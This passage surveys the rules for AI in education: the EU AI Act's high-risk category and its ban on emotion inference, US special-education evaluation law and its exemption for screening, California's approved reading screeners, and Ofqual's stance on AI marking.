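The EU's AI Act is the main exception. It classes as high-risk the systems that decide admission, evaluate learning outcomes or assess what level of education a person should receive. Models that sort pupils into special classes or grade essays would probably qualify. Providers of high-risk educational systems must meet the same requirements on representative data as makers of medical devices, but they assess their own compliance, without review by an outside body before sale. Public schools must also assess which groups a system could harm before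 they use it.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned schools from using systems that infer emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Systems that rely only on a student's answers and requests for help probably fall outside the ban.

American federal law sets standards for evaluating a child for special education but largely exempts the screening that comes before. In an evaluation, the school must use methods that are valid for the purpose and do not discriminate by race or culture, and where feasible it must test in the language most likely to give accurate information. Screening by a teacher or specialist to choose teaching strategies does not count as an evaluation. If a screening model wrongly clears a child who is still learning English, that child could miss the evaluation where these protections apply.

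Some states fill part of this gap. California appointed a panel to choose the instruments that schools may use to screen young children for reading difficulties. Under state law, these should suit pupils' languages and cultures. In December 2024 the panel approved four, including Amira, which uses speech recognition to score children reading aloud.

Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, stated in 2024 that using AI as the sole marker of a student's work in a regulated qualification does not comply with its rules. This restriction does not apply to schools that use the same software to decide which pupils need extra help.
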